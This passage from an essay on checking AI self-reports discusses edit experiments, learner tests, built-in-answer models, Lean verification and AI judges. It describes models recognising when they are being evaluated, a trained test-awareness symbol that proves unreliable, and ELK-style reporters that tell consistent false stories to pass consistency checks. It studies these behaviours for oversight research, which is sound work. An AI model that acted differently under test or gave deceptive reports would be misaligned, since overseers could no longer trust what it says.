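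One edit is rarely enough to test a report. With the random-number function, renaming either "max" or "min" alone removed most of the errors, so the combination of the two names seems to have misled Gemma. When the names were "upper" and "lower", 57% of responses still contained errors. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. An experimenter who had tried only the comment might have concluded that the names hardly mattered.

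A failed edit can also make a true report look false. If either of two factors is enough to produce an answer, removing the one the report named leaves the answer unchanged. A successful edit can mislead too, because it may have changed more than the stated factor.

The experimenter must be able to make the change without altering anything else and recognise the result, which for some claims takes very little skill. Someone who knows only how to set up a chessboard could check whether AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depends on the black pawn being on h6, by putting the pawn back on h7 and running the program again. Varying how well White's pieces work together would require understanding much of the game. A report that names a concrete factor is easier to test, but a system that reported only such factors might leave out the most important part of its skill.

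If overseers can run the experiment, they don't need the system to predict the result, so its report is mainly useful for suggesting what to change. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that anyone has yet shown activation tools to be useful even for this. They gave Opus descriptions of four puzzling behaviours from the work on natural language autoencoders, including the English prompts that got Russian replies, and it could guess the cause of each. But people who already knew the answers wrote those descriptions, which is easier than deciding what to describe during a real investigation.

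### Rebuilding an activation and teaching a learner

Reconstruction, the test used in natural language autoencoders, checks whether a text contains enough information for a trained reader to rebuild one of a model's activations. The test relies on a reader with the model's own abilities, and a text can pass even if some of its sentences are false.

Measuring whether a learner improves is a more direct test of whether a report is useful. The grandmaster study did this with people who were almost good enough to find AlphaZero's moves alone. If even the best people are too far behind, researchers can use an AI student, as Schut and colleagues did when they filtered their concepts. The student must be able to understand the material, and researchers need a way to score its work that doesn't depend on the report.

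A better score shows that the report helped that student, but it doesn't show that the report is faithful, as with the cycling tip. Students may also improve because they get extra practice or because the report encourages them to try unusual answers. Researchers could check this by giving similar students a report of the same length with the important claims reversed. If those students improved as much, the content of the claims could not explain the improvement.

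### Models built with a known answer

Researchers can test a reporting method by applying it to a model whose hidden state or rule they chose themselves, as Plunkett and colleagues did with random preferences. A failure is informative because the researchers can tell a false report from a true one that sounds odd.

Such tests are particularly needed for detecting whether a model knows it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone counting only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

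Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide the missing label by training a model to use the symbol §. The activation oracles, simple classifiers and the Jacobian lens could not reliably predict the symbol from earlier activations.

But the symbol is also a trained self-report, so it needs checking too. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol in 5% of responses, and in 94% when its instructions said it was being evaluated. On one set of tasks where the model acts as an agent, the same statement raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The model had just read that it was being tested, so the missing symbol on those tasks is poor evidence that it didn't know.

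Success on a built model may also not carry over to ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues tried three kinds of activation tool, all of which had helped auditors find traits that researchers had trained into models. They suggest that these traits show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already, and the auditor needs to know how it led to the mistake.

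These tests also assume that the people who build the model know the right answer, since they can't deliberately build in a skill that nobody understands. Researchers could train a network to imitate a program with a known method and see whether its reports describe that method. But the network might learn to produce the same answers in some other way, and an honest report would then look wrong.

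### Agreement between methods

When two methods give the same account, it is less likely that a fault in only one of them explains it. How much the agreement shows depends on how independent the methods are, as Goldman's argument about experts implies. A natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle often both start as copies of the target model, and both may draw on the text it has just read. Agreement between one of them and an experiment that edits the prompt is better evidence. To judge how independent the methods are, an overseer has to understand how they work but doesn't need the skill they describe.

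Checking a single reporter for consistency is an even weaker test. Christiano and colleagues consider comparing its answers about nearly identical events in the vault. If it mentions tampering only when the camera would reveal it, people might suspect that it is predicting what they would conclude from the footage. But a reporter trained to pass such checks could learn to tell a consistent false story. Christiano and colleagues suspect that any such check would let some false story through, though they don't consider their argument conclusive. Even then, finding that story might take so much computation that answering honestly would be easier.

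Rewarding a reporter for varied answers has a similar weakness. The reward is meant to favor a translator, whose answers should depend on details of the predictor's state that a human simulator ignores. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a simulator could use those details as random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, then describe that world. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state even though it wasn't reporting what the state represents.

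### Checking the outcome

People can sometimes verify what a system has achieved without knowing how it did so. For example, an AI model can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. The person running the check does not need to be able to find or follow the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed result, because a small mistake in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

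The check doesn't show how the model found the proof. The model might have tried thousands of approaches, adapted an argument from an old paper or started from an idea that doesn't appear in the final version. If it also claimed to have started by noticing a certain symmetry, Lean would accept the proof whether or not that claim was true. Mathematicians could still learn a lot from the proof, as chess players learn from a game without knowing how the winner chose the moves.

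A verified result is enough for many purposes. An overseer who only wants a true theorem has little reason to care how the model arrived at it, but one who wants to know whether the model will succeed on the next problem, or whether it has a hidden motive, needs evidence from other tests.

Few skills have a checker like Lean. Outsiders have no result to check on what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, such as moral judgement. In other fields, the result may come too late, or the system may be able to influence the measurement. The vault's camera was supposed to check the outcome, but the successful thief defeated it.

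### An AI in place of the human receiver

Most of these tests need many trials, so researchers often use AI models as receivers. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the test is meant to establish. If a report lets a weak model predict a strong one, it must contain usable information about the strong model or help the weak model make better use of the case, but a person may still not be able to use the report.

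Hong and Roth found that explanations raised the weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average, the stronger one's by about 15, and people's by two. These gains are not fully comparable, because the AI judges saw explanations from three models and could apparently decline to guess, so an explanation might have made them more willing to answer. But two random guessers would agree half the time, and on the questions that people also answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, which is far too low for it to replace them.

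A weaker AI is not necessarily a better stand-in than a stronger one for a person who lacks the skill, because people and weak models lack different abilities. A person may see at once that an explanation is irrelevant but fail to follow a long, valid one. The choice of stand-in can decide the result, as it did with the trained explanations that helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. Researchers who use a stand-in should first check, on a sample of the same reports, that the ones that help or mislead it do the same to people.

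An AI as skilled as the system can follow reports that people cannot, and may notice when an explanation doesn't fit the work. But if it comes from the same model family, it may share the system's mistakes or understand expressions that mean nothing to people, like the machine-only synonyms from neologism learning. Mayne and colleagues used predictors from neither the model's family nor the explainer's in their test with swapped explanations. This makes such problems less likely but does not rule them out, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

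Stronger AI assistants could instead teach people enough to judge for themselves. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this will always be affordable. They think a program that can predict how a protein folds and explain why might cost much more to train than one that can only predict it. People would then have to choose between a skilled system that they could not fully question and a less skilled one that they could.

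Even with capable stand-ins, people have to decide what a report is for and which mistakes would matter. They also have to choose the test cases, including some that would fool an observer but where the truth will later be learned in another way. In the vault example, an AI judge could compare thousands of the reporter's answers with the camera footage, but someone would still have to put the diamond on a scale that the system cannot reach.
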